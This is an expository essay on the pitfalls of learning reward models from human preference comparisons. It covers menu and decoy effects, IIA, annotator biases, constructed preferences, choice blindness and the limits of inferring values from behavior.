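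McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, tested every implication of random-ordering models at once. Each of 141 people chose six times from each of the 26 possible menus of two or more lotteries from a set of five. These menus are enough to check all the Block–Marschak inequalities. The researchers then used Bayes factors to compare a model that satisfies the inequalities with one that allows any choice probabilities.

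McCausland and colleagues found strong evidence against random utility for only four people. For most of the others, the data favored random utility, though moderately at best, which is understandable with six choices per menu. Together, the results were strong evidence that a large majority of participants satisfied random utility. But the researchers modeled their lotteries on the gambles Tversky used to provoke cycles, which contain no decoys, so someone could easily satisfy random utility in this experiment and still be swayed by a decoy in a shop.

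None of these experiments used chatbot replies. A decoy would affect an annotator only if she noticed that one long reply was worse than another in every respect, which may be hard to do. The similarity effect requires only near-duplicates, and a chatbot can produce any number of those.

### Why labeling in pairs hides menu effects

A dataset of separate pairs can't show a menu effect directly, because annotators never see the same two replies alongside a third. It can still reveal some violations indirectly. If the pairwise choice probabilities break the product rule, Luce's IIA can't hold across larger menus, and if they break the triangle inequality, regularity can't hold. But the probabilities can satisfy both conditions even when adding a third reply would change which of two replies annotators prefer.

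The causes of menu effects remain when an annotator sees only two replies. She still judges each in light of the other. In the deposit example, the annotator's preferences formed a cycle because what counted in a reply's favor depended on the reply it was compared with. Groups of annotators who want different things also still disagree, and their disagreement would produce a similarity effect if a menu contained two replies of the same kind.

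Annotators sometimes see more replies than appear in each recorded comparison. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, ranked several replies at once, and Ouyang and colleagues then split each ranking into pairs. A decoy among the replies could have influenced how a labeler ranked the others, but this would not be visible in the pairs.

### When annotators choose from more than two replies

Nearly every piece of text has many close paraphrases. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine a chatbot that guesses people's favorite pet, in a population where half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If the options also include "feline", the cat lovers divide between the two words, so the shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent. A Luce model with equal scores predicts a third for each, so adding a synonym for "cat" wrongly lowers the predicted share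 for "dog" from 50 percent to a third.

Xu and colleagues showed that this mistake can reverse what a reward model learns. They asked two OpenAI models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, while GPT-4 added some information about him. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, telling it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in 70 percent of cases and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the other 30 percent. It picked a GPT-4 reply about 70 percent of the time, regardless of how many replies it had to choose from.

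The researchers trained one reward model on 800 menus with one reply from each source, and another on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies. The loss for larger menus comes from Luce's formula:

loss = − average of log( exp(r(chosen reply)) / the sum of exp(r(y)) over every reply y on the menu )

With pairs, GPT-4's style wins 70 percent of the choices, and the fit puts it ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With four replies, the three from GPT-4 split that 70 percent and get about 23 percent each, while the one from GPT-3.5 gets 30 percent. The fit compares the shares of individual replies, so it puts GPT-3.5's style ahead by log(0.30/0.233), or 0.25, even though most annotators still prefer GPT-4's.

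The trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. On 1,000 new pairs, the network trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70 percent of choices, roughly the best possible when the annotators split 70 to 30. The network trained on menus of four did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's replies higher. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators with two sharply different goals, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the arithmetic would be the same for human annotators who split the same way.

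In this setup, a style gets the higher score only if its share of the choices is larger than its share of the menu. GPT-4 supplied 75 percent of the replies but won only 70 percent of the choices, so its style got the lower score. Winning 80 percent would have been enough to reverse this. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for menus that a chatbot generates at random. If a chatbot writes the majority's preferred style 80 percent of the time and each menu contains four of its replies, that style makes up 66 percent of the replies, on average, in menus with both styles. The fit then favors the other style whenever the majority is smaller than 66 percent. A chatbot that already writes mostly in the preferred style therefore needs a larger majority to avoid learning the opposite preference.

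Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust. The obvious conversion, recording a win for the chosen reply over each of the others, doesn't help here. A chosen GPT-4 reply beats only one GPT-3.5 reply, while a chosen GPT-3.5 reply beats three from GPT-4. Over ten menus, GPT-4 would win seven comparisons between the styles and GPT-3.5 would win nine, which gives the same wrong gap of 0.25. A full ranking would solve the problem, because each annotator who prefers GPT-4's style would put all three of its replies above the GPT-3.5 one. Ouyang and colleagues split full rankings into pairs, so their method avoids this error. The error could still affect systems in which a person picks one picture or suggested message from several.

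Some training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which tries to make a chatbot reflect the variety of people's preferences, treats the log-probability of a reply as its reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a brief idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40 percent prefer an elaborate one with 100. Pairs teach the chatbot to make each brief wording 1.5 times as likely as each elaborate one. Without a penalty for drift, the brief idea's total probability is then

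10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + 100) = 0.13

so the chatbot expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time. RLHF and DPO avoid this error when they learn from pairs, because the best policy multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its score. The number of wordings then matters only through the reference model.

### Two conditions with the same name

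In voting theory, the name independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) refers to a different condition. Luce's IIA concerns how often people choose each option from different menus. The voting-theory condition applies to rules for combining people's rankings, and requires a rule's decision between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tests RLHF against the social-choice condition. In its example, five people rank three colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but the Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. If the first two people moved green to the bottom of their rankings, blue would win by 8 points to 7, even though nobody had changed their mind about red and blue.

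Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color. When the comparisons involved only red and blue, the model trained with RLHF nearly always answered blue. When they also involved green, it nearly always answered red. A second copy, trained to approximate a maximal lottery, answered blue in both cases. (A maximal lottery is a voting rule that gives the same result as the Nash policy described earlier.)

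Green has no menu effect on the choice between red and blue. If each person picked a favorite color, blue would get three votes and red two, whether or not green was on the menu. The reversal comes entirely from the way RLHF adds up wins. A fitted Bradley–Terry model always satisfies Luce's IIA, because its scores don't depend on the menu, even though the procedure that produced those scores violates the social-choice version of IIA. Switching to maximal lotteries fixes the aggregation but wouldn't correct for a decoy that had influenced the annotators' answers.

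### Models in which utility depends on the menu

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option change the utility of the others. In their context-dependent model, the presence of option z adds an amount u(x,z), which can be negative, to the utility of option x. These amounts then go into Luce's formula:

P_S(x) = exp(U_S(x)) / (the sum of exp(U_S(y)) over every y in S)

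where U_S(x) is the sum of u(x,z) over every other option z in menu S.

This model can produce an attraction effect. Suppose u(A,D) is 1, u(D,A) is −1, u(D,B) is −2, and the other amounts are zero. In pairwise choices, A and B split evenly, and each beats D 88 percent of the time. When all three are available, A, B and D have utilities of 1, 0 and −3, so A wins 72 percent of choices, B 27 percent and D 1 percent.

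If u(A,D) is instead 0 and u(D,A) is −2, the results for every pair stay the same, but A and B each get about half of the choices from the full menu. A Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs perfectly in both cases and gives A and B equal scores, so even a perfect fit to pairs doesn't rule out a strong attraction effect. Seshadri and colleagues prove more generally that choices from menus of a single size never determine the amounts in their model.

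The model also needs far more parameters than Luce's, though far fewer than a model that allows any choice probabilities in any menu.

| Model | Parameters for n options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | n − 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Context-dependent | n(n − 1) − 1 | 19 | 89 |
| Any choice probabilities | (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 | 49 | 4,097 |

Seshadri and colleagues tested their context-dependent model on about 8,200 trips to work and to shops around San Francisco. They firmly rejected IIA, and their model predicted travelers' choices on held-out data better than Luce's. Different travelers had different means of transport available, so some of the apparent menu effect could come from differences between people. However, their model also outperformed mixtures of Luce models, which allow for such differences.

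Estimating a separate amount for each pair of replies would be impractical for a reward model, because most replies appear only once. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, use features of the options instead. In their linear context logit, the weight on each feature depends on the average features of the options on offer. For example, a diner might care more about the wine list and less about quick service when all the available restaurants are expensive. In hotel booking data, people who saw more hotels on sale seemed willing to pay more, although Tomlinson and Benson warn that such correlations may not be causal.

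With d features, the linear context logit has d ordinary weights and d² menu effects. Three features give 12 parameters, whereas an embedding of 4,096 numbers would have about 16.8 million. That isn't many for a language model, but estimating them reliably would require data on choices from many different menus.

A developer who used a context-dependent model would also have to choose a menu for scoring each reply. Chatbot users usually see one reply at a time, but in Seshadri and colleagues' formula, a menu of one leaves no other options to sum over, so every reply has a utility of zero.

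## Framing, order and answers with no preference behind them

Even when the menu stays the same, an annotator's choice between two replies can depend on things that ideally wouldn't matter, such as which reply is longer, which one is on the left, or how the user worded the question. Some are easy to remove, but others are impossible to tell apart from quality.

### Bias that looks like quality

Suppose an annotator's utility for reply y is u(y), but longer replies also appeal to her more than their content warrants. Let z(y) be the reply's length and b the strength of this pull. If her errors otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, she chooses reply 1 over reply 2 with probability

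p = σ( [u(y₁) + b·z(y₁)] − [u(y₂) + b·z(y₂)] )

If we define r(y) = u(y) + b·z(y), the formula becomes σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), which is what Bradley–Terry predicts for an unbiased annotator with utility r. Both descriptions give every choice the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them, and the fitted score is r, which includes the bias.

For example, suppose she values the content of a short reply about stale bread 0.5 more than that of a longer one, but length adds 0.8 to the longer reply's appeal. The longer reply comes out 0.3 ahead, so she chooses it 57 percent of the time. Her choices satisfy the product rule, strong transitivity and regularity, so none of those tests would reveal the bias.

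Adding a separate length term to the model doesn't solve the problem. The network's input is the whole reply, so its score can already depend on length, and moving part of the length effect between the score and the separate term leaves every prediction unchanged. The developer has to decide how much of the preference for longer replies counts as quality. Some of it sometimes should, because a very terse explanation can be hard to follow.

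Wu found a correlation of 0.16 between length and score in a reward model trained on unaltered labels, and took this as confirmation of length bias. But longer replies may also contain more useful information. Part of the correlation may come from the network rather than the annotators, since the networks Wu trained with half the labels reversed also favored long replies.

Position is easier to deal with because it isn't part of the reply. Suppose the annotator would choose the reply with the storage tip 70 percent of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.85. Suppose also that being on the left adds 1 to a reply's appeal. She then chooses the reply with the tip 86 percent of the time when it is on the left and 46 percent when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.85 and −0.15, so half their sum is 0.85, the utility gap, and half their difference is 1,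 the effect of position. A developer who varies and records the positions can therefore estimate both.

If the developer randomizes the positions but leaves them out of the model, the scores are still in the right order but too close together. She chooses the reply with the tip 66 percent of the time overall, which gives a gap of 0.68. The bias no longer favors either reply, but it makes her look less reliable. But if one chatbot's replies always appear on the left, position is as hard to separate from quality as length is.

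Position can strongly affect choices when people have little else to go on. Wu recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. A Luce model that ignored position would estimate the rightmost pair's utility as nearly log 4, or 1.39, higher than the leftmost pair's, although the true difference was zero.

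Randomizing works less well for wording than for order. Swapping the positions of two replies gives the other reply the same advantage, so the errors in the two layouts go in opposite directions. The errors from two wordings of a question may not balance this way. Suppose annotators choose the encouraging reply about the operation 70 percent of the time when the text gives the survival rate, and 40 percent when it gives the death rate. If nine questions in ten use the survival rate, the encouraging reply wins 67 percent of the time overall. If nine in ten use the death rate, it wins only 43 percent. An even mix gives 55 percent, but we have no particular reason to treat that as their real preference.

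A reward model that takes the question as input can also learn a different reward gap between the answers for each wording. It would then predict the annotators' choices well, and it would train the chatbot to be encouraging or cautious depending on how the user words the same fact.

### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

The algebra assumes that the annotator has a utility u, which the bias then distorts. Ghafouri and colleagues review several decades of research suggesting that there is sometimes no such utility. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. A reward model trained on the choices would rank A first, while one trained on the ratings would rank B first. More data of either kind wouldn't resolve the conflict, and it is hard to say which ranking is wrong.

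Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. An annotator judging two replies to a grieving user might think first about kindness on Monday and about practical help on Thursday, and both judgments could be sincere.

The political scientist Philip Converse described a more extreme case in 1964. On several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no stable opinion to report. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change the distribution of answers a lot.

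Three annotators might each choose reply A over reply B half the time for different reasons. One may think the two replies are equally good. Another may think A is much more accurate and B much kinder, and be unable to decide which matters more. A third may have no view and click either reply to get to the next question. Bradley–Terry gives the replies equal scores in all three cases.

Further questions could help tell these annotators apart. If the developer fixed a clumsy sentence in A, the indifferent annotator should lean toward A, but the torn one might hardly move, because the fix doesn't settle her conflict. A reminder that accuracy matters could sway the torn annotator a lot, but should have little effect on someone who thinks the replies are equally accurate. The annotator with no view might press a "can't judge" button if there were one.

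Someone with no view needn't split her choices evenly, though. If she answers at random, her choices shrink the score gaps without changing the order, as discussed earlier. But if she gets through the batch by picking the longer reply, her answers will show a strong, repeatable preference for length, and they will consist entirely of the bias term.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two rating datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had rated and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

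Some of these differences may have been justified, because the items weren't always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 44 had exactly the same prompt, reply and chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues manually classified 25 of those 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes about the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another annotator gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Both labels depend on which preferences the researchers could imagine, and the researchers acknowledge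 that different mental processes could produce the same ratings.

Ratings can also be inconsistent when comparisons would not be. The annotator may not have known what rating to give a greeting, but she would presumably still prefer it to an insult every time.

For PluriHarms, the researchers examined three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
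|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor prompts produced large differences about equally often, but those differences would affect a trained model differently. For the app, some annotators rated the first wording higher and others the second, so the averages barely changed. Chance alone could produce this pattern. For the reactor, the first wording raised the average by 15 points, and a model trained on the ratings would learn that one request is more harmful than the other. These results can't show how common such effects are, because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided which wordings were equivalent.

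### How much inconsistency changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency shifts harm ratings in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of her ratings on that theme by the variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random. A ratio well below 1 means she rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

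Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because the less consistent annotators are systematically more lenient.

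The 13 points are the gap in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, although the paper describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. The paper's appendix reports 17 flips for panels drawn from the more consistent half and 11 for panels drawn from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6 percent. Some close verdicts would flip with any change of panel, so panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison.

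A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators contradict themselves. Someone who rates a graphic request about self-harm far above a cautious question about its risks will have a higher ratio and a lower average than someone who rates both near 100. The apparent link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect how finely annotators distinguish between prompts on the same theme.

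Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random utility model is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts because she weighs legitimate considerations differently each time, they would call this a weak preference for A and consider training on it defensible. This interpretation is closer to a random-ordering model than to the noise reading, since none of her answers has to be a mistake. They object that random utility models don't distinguish her from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the replies.

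Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5 percent of the items to find the least reliable annotators. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, this would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeats wouldn't reveal an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because her answers would be consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or downweighting unreliable answers would improve the reward models.

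### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their recorded choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF. After some choices, the next page showed the selected reply and asked for a written reason. For four of each person's 20 choices, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice.

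The 50 participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of them noticed none. Psychologists call this failure *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments had found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

In one case, a participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other reply in its place, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But only 42 of the 200 written reasons clearly referred to the substituted reply. Another 69 matched the reply the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Many people who didn't report a swap therefore still seemed to have some memory of what they had liked.

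The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu made each swap after the person had chosen, and didn't ask anyone to make the same comparison again. Someone might choose the same reply every time and still not report a substitution, because she trusts the software, has forgotten the exact text, or doesn't think it's worth complaining. The 91 percent is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, and it can't show where ordinary annotators fall on the scale of Wu's label-reversal experiment.

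Wu's results show that an annotator's explanation or confirmation of an answer is weak evidence of a stable preference. This makes it less convincing to separate mistakes from changes of taste by showing her an earlier answer and asking whether she wants to correct it, because she might accept whichever answer the screen attributes to her. Having her repeat the comparison without seeing her earlier answer would be a better test.

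### Trusting some comparisons less than others

One proposed remedy is to give less weight to choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a reliability w to the Bradley–Terry formula and let it vary between comparisons:

p = σ( w · (r₁ − r₂) )

A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The reliability is then

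w = σ( k · (θ − D) )

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply reliability falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a reliability of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the formula comes close to either keeping or deleting each label.

Lowering the reliability w of a whole pair would not remove a bias, because a low w represents more random error, while a bias pushes choices consistently in one direction. Suppose three annotators in four choose the answer that the bias favors. With w = 1, the fit puts that answer ahead by log 3, or 1.10. With w = 0.5, its lead doubles to 2.20, because the same majority among less reliable annotators implies a larger difference in quality.

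The method works because w depends on which answer the annotator chose. If the three biased choices have a reliability of 0.002 and the correct one has 0.998, the fit in effect follows the judge rather than the majority and puts the correct answer about 5.6 ahead.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. The researchers simulated the labels instead of using human annotators, usually giving each question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

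On the larger set of questions, a language model answered 42.4 percent correctly before this training. Training with a fixed reliability reduced this to under 2 percent, whatever the value, while the adjusted reliabilities raised it to 67.6 percent. On the smaller set, the researchers also tried basing reliability on the question alone, so it no longer depended on the answer chosen. The model then got 9.4 percent right, about the same as the 9.9 percent for ordinary training, as expected from the algebra.

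The results also depended heavily on the judge. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders to offset its position bias, and used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct cases where its verdicts were reversed. The method's gain over ordinary training was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge then identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four it identified with less than 55 percent accuracy.

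Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's choices may be paternalistic, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defense is good for the Linda question, which has a correct answer, but much weaker for the two replies about the operation, where the annotator's preference changes with the wording and neither preference is clearly wrong. If the judge flags the encouraging reply as biased, the reward model will learn the judge's preference for caution.

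### Changing how people are asked

Another approach is to influence how annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes in a simple driving game. Participants learned how many points each event was worth. Those points defined the true reward, so the researchers could check whether training on the comparisons recovered it.

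The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two ways of judging a route. *Partial return* adds up the points earned during the clip. *Regret* measures how far the driver's moves fell short of the best available ones. The two measures can rank routes differently, for example when one route collects more coins during the clip and the other heads straight for a much larger prize that the driver will reach after the clip ends.

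In the first experiment, the screen showed each route's partial return or regret. People's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better than a control group's did, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. Showing these numbers is impractical as a remedy because calculating them requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn.

Next, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of people to calculate regret and another to calculate partial return, and to use that quantity in their comparisons. Both groups' choices fit the intended model better. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but the rewards learned after training in partial return led to comparatively poor driving. So making people's answers fit a model better doesn't necessarily make the learned reward more accurate.

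The partial return training carried over to a second game with different rules, but people trained in regret fit the regret model there no better than the control group did. The researchers suspect that learning both the method and a new game had tired them out. Rewording the question was the simplest intervention, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

Most chatbot training compares single replies, for which the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. Companies could still apply the general approach by training annotators and rewriting their instructions. But chatbot replies have no table of points, so a company can't check whether its training has helped annotators express their preferences or has replaced those preferences. If it taught the annotator in the deposit example to put accuracy first, her cycle would disappear, and the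 scores would record the company's rule for resolving her conflict.

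## Whether the noise reading shows that people have coherent values

Developers fit one score per reply to annotators who contradict themselves, and a natural defense of this practice has four steps:

1. People's choices are inconsistent.
2. A fixed utility plus random error can produce inconsistent choices.
3. So inconsistency doesn't show that people have no fixed utility.
4. So people have coherent values, which a reward model can learn.

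Coherent values here means a single ranking of the options that stays the same from one occasion to the next.

The third step follows from the second. If a fixed utility plus error could have led the annotator to choose the reply with the storage tip seven times in ten, her three contrary answers can't prove that she has no fixed utility. But this step covers only inconsistencies that a plausible amount of error could produce. It doesn't cover her firm cycle about the deposit, because whatever ranking we gave her, she would choose against it every time on at least one pair.

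The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Her seven-in-ten split is compatible with a fixed utility, but equally with a taste that changes from day to day or an opinion she forms on the spot. We would need evidence that favors a fixed utility over these alternatives. The most obvious source is the success of the models themselves, but whether it could provide that evidence depends heavily on which class of model we mean.

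### One utility or many rankings

Independent-noise models assume what the fourth step requires, one fixed utility per option. They also make predictions that choice data could contradict. If people's choices always satisfied strong stochastic transitivity and never depended on the menu or the wording, that would be decent evidence for a fixed utility. In fact, a minority of people probably have stable preference cycles over gambles designed to produce such cycles, and decoys and wording change some choices. A fixed utility may still be a good approximation for many people and many sets of options, but a developer has to check this case by case.

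Random-ordering models assume much less than independent-noise models, so they pass many of the tests that independent-noise models fail. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to a part of the brain involved in valuing options, used a random-ordering model. Participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and the researchers checked whether the results satisfied the triangle inequality. A random-ordering model allows preferences to be unstable but still transitive.

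A person whose preferences are transitive in this sense is coherent at each moment but may not be coherent over time. In the extreme case, someone draws one of the six possible rankings of three replies at random each time she chooses. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, and her choices fit a random-ordering model perfectly, but she has no lasting preference for a reward model to learn.

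Independent-noise models would support the fourth step, but some data contradict them. Random-ordering models fit more of the data, but their success isn't evidence that a person has one ranking. A compromise is to require only weak stochastic transitivity, which keeps the single ranking and allows more kinds of inconsistency. But it still rules out majority cycles like the one Jim's advisor had, which involved no mistakes.

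### Whether an average is target enough

The best reply is that a developer doesn't need a single ranking. If an annotator's rankings vary but the probability of each ranking stays the same, those probabilities are a definite fact about her, and the developer could learn a good deal about them from enough data of the right kind. The developer could then aim for whatever is best on average.

Choosing by an average can make sense. Suppose the three meeting places are one, eight and nine minutes' walk from where Jim's advisor has just taught, and each place is at each of these distances on one of her three teaching days. Each place is then six minutes away on average. A courtyard in the middle of campus is always five minutes away, so it has the shortest average walk, although she would never choose it if she could pick any of the four places on the day. If Jim had to book one place for the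 whole term, he should book the courtyard. If he could ask where she was teaching, he should, because she would then walk for one minute instead of five.

This average depends on more than her rankings. If the path to the courtyard were steep and took seven minutes, the courtyard would still come second every day and her choices would not change, but it would now have the longest average walk. Jim can time the walks, but nobody can measure how much better one reply is than another in the same way. Applied researchers usually get the missing quantities from a model. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, a paper on such work, explains that once analysts have specified a distribution of utilities, they can integrate over it to calculate choice probabilities, and integrate again to calculate welfare. The welfare figures then depend on the distribution they specified.

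The developer also has to decide which occasions to average over. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. A survey after lunch would therefore give a different average from one at five o'clock. Counting both times equally is also the developer's decision, because the workers' choices don't determine how to weight them.

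So the reply works. A stable distribution can be a good target, and a chatbot that can't detect a user's mood may have to use some kind of average. But the developer has supplied the unit and the weights, so the average is partly the developer's construction, and it may be something the person never ranks first.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far the argument has assumed that we know roughly how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behavior in every situation is a policy π, and a planner and a reward function explain it if

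p(R) = π

They then suppose that an observer knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help. Her behavior is still compatible with any reward function, because for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

The same problem arises with the annotator's seven-in-ten preference for the storage tip. At least four explanations fit it equally well:

- She likes the tip, with a utility gap of 0.85, and picks the reply she likes less three times in ten.
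- She dislikes the tip by the same amount, and picks the reply she likes less seven times in ten.
- She doesn't care about either reply, and has a habit of picking the one with the tip 70 percent of the time.
- She wants to answer exactly as she does, and never makes a mistake.

The Bradley–Terry model selects the first explanation by assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the more general version that AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is

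P(c) ∝ exp( β · E[U(c)] )

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β ranges from zero, where choice is random, to infinity, where choice is always optimal. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the same choices also fit a person who has the opposite utilities and tends to choose the worse options. Researchers rule out this second explanation by assuming that β is positive, which is very reasonable, but they don't learn β's sign from the choices.

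Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the last three, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behavior, so no pair that explains her behavior can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, add almost nothing to a description of her behavior, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that reverses both her wants and her competence only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as simple.

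A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the realistic explanation the shortest program. They assume a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs.

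Without any assumption about the planner, whatever an AI system does, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible. This result doesn't imply that people have no preferences, or that all four explanations are equally believable. People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they call *normative assumptions*. The noise reading is one of these assumptions, and a developer who adopts it can't cite the fitted scores as proof that it was right.

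### Assumptions and evidence that could help

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and computing power. An annotator who skims two long replies and picks the better-formatted one is saving effort, so a model can explain her mistake without assuming that she values formatting above accuracy. A model based on resource rationality also gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. This rules out the possibility that an annotator works hard to find the reply she likes and then picks the other one.

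The noise reading doesn't rule out an annotator who wants to answer exactly as she does, because she never makes a mistake that needs explaining. To exclude her, a developer must also assume limits on what people can want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this problem. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted utility function could assign 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Reward models give similar replies similar scores, which rules out such functions in practice. That restriction seems sensible, but it is a further assumption about people's values.

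Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality will solve the problem in practice. One version treats today's biases as good strategies for the environments in which humans evolved. They object that this version would be extremely difficult to work out, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Evidence about a person's internal decision process might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see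 that she decides by estimating her chance of winning from the cards and calling when it is above half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. Nothing in a brain is labeled as the chance of winning, as a variable in a computer program may be. We could also watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually settle the question in real life, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

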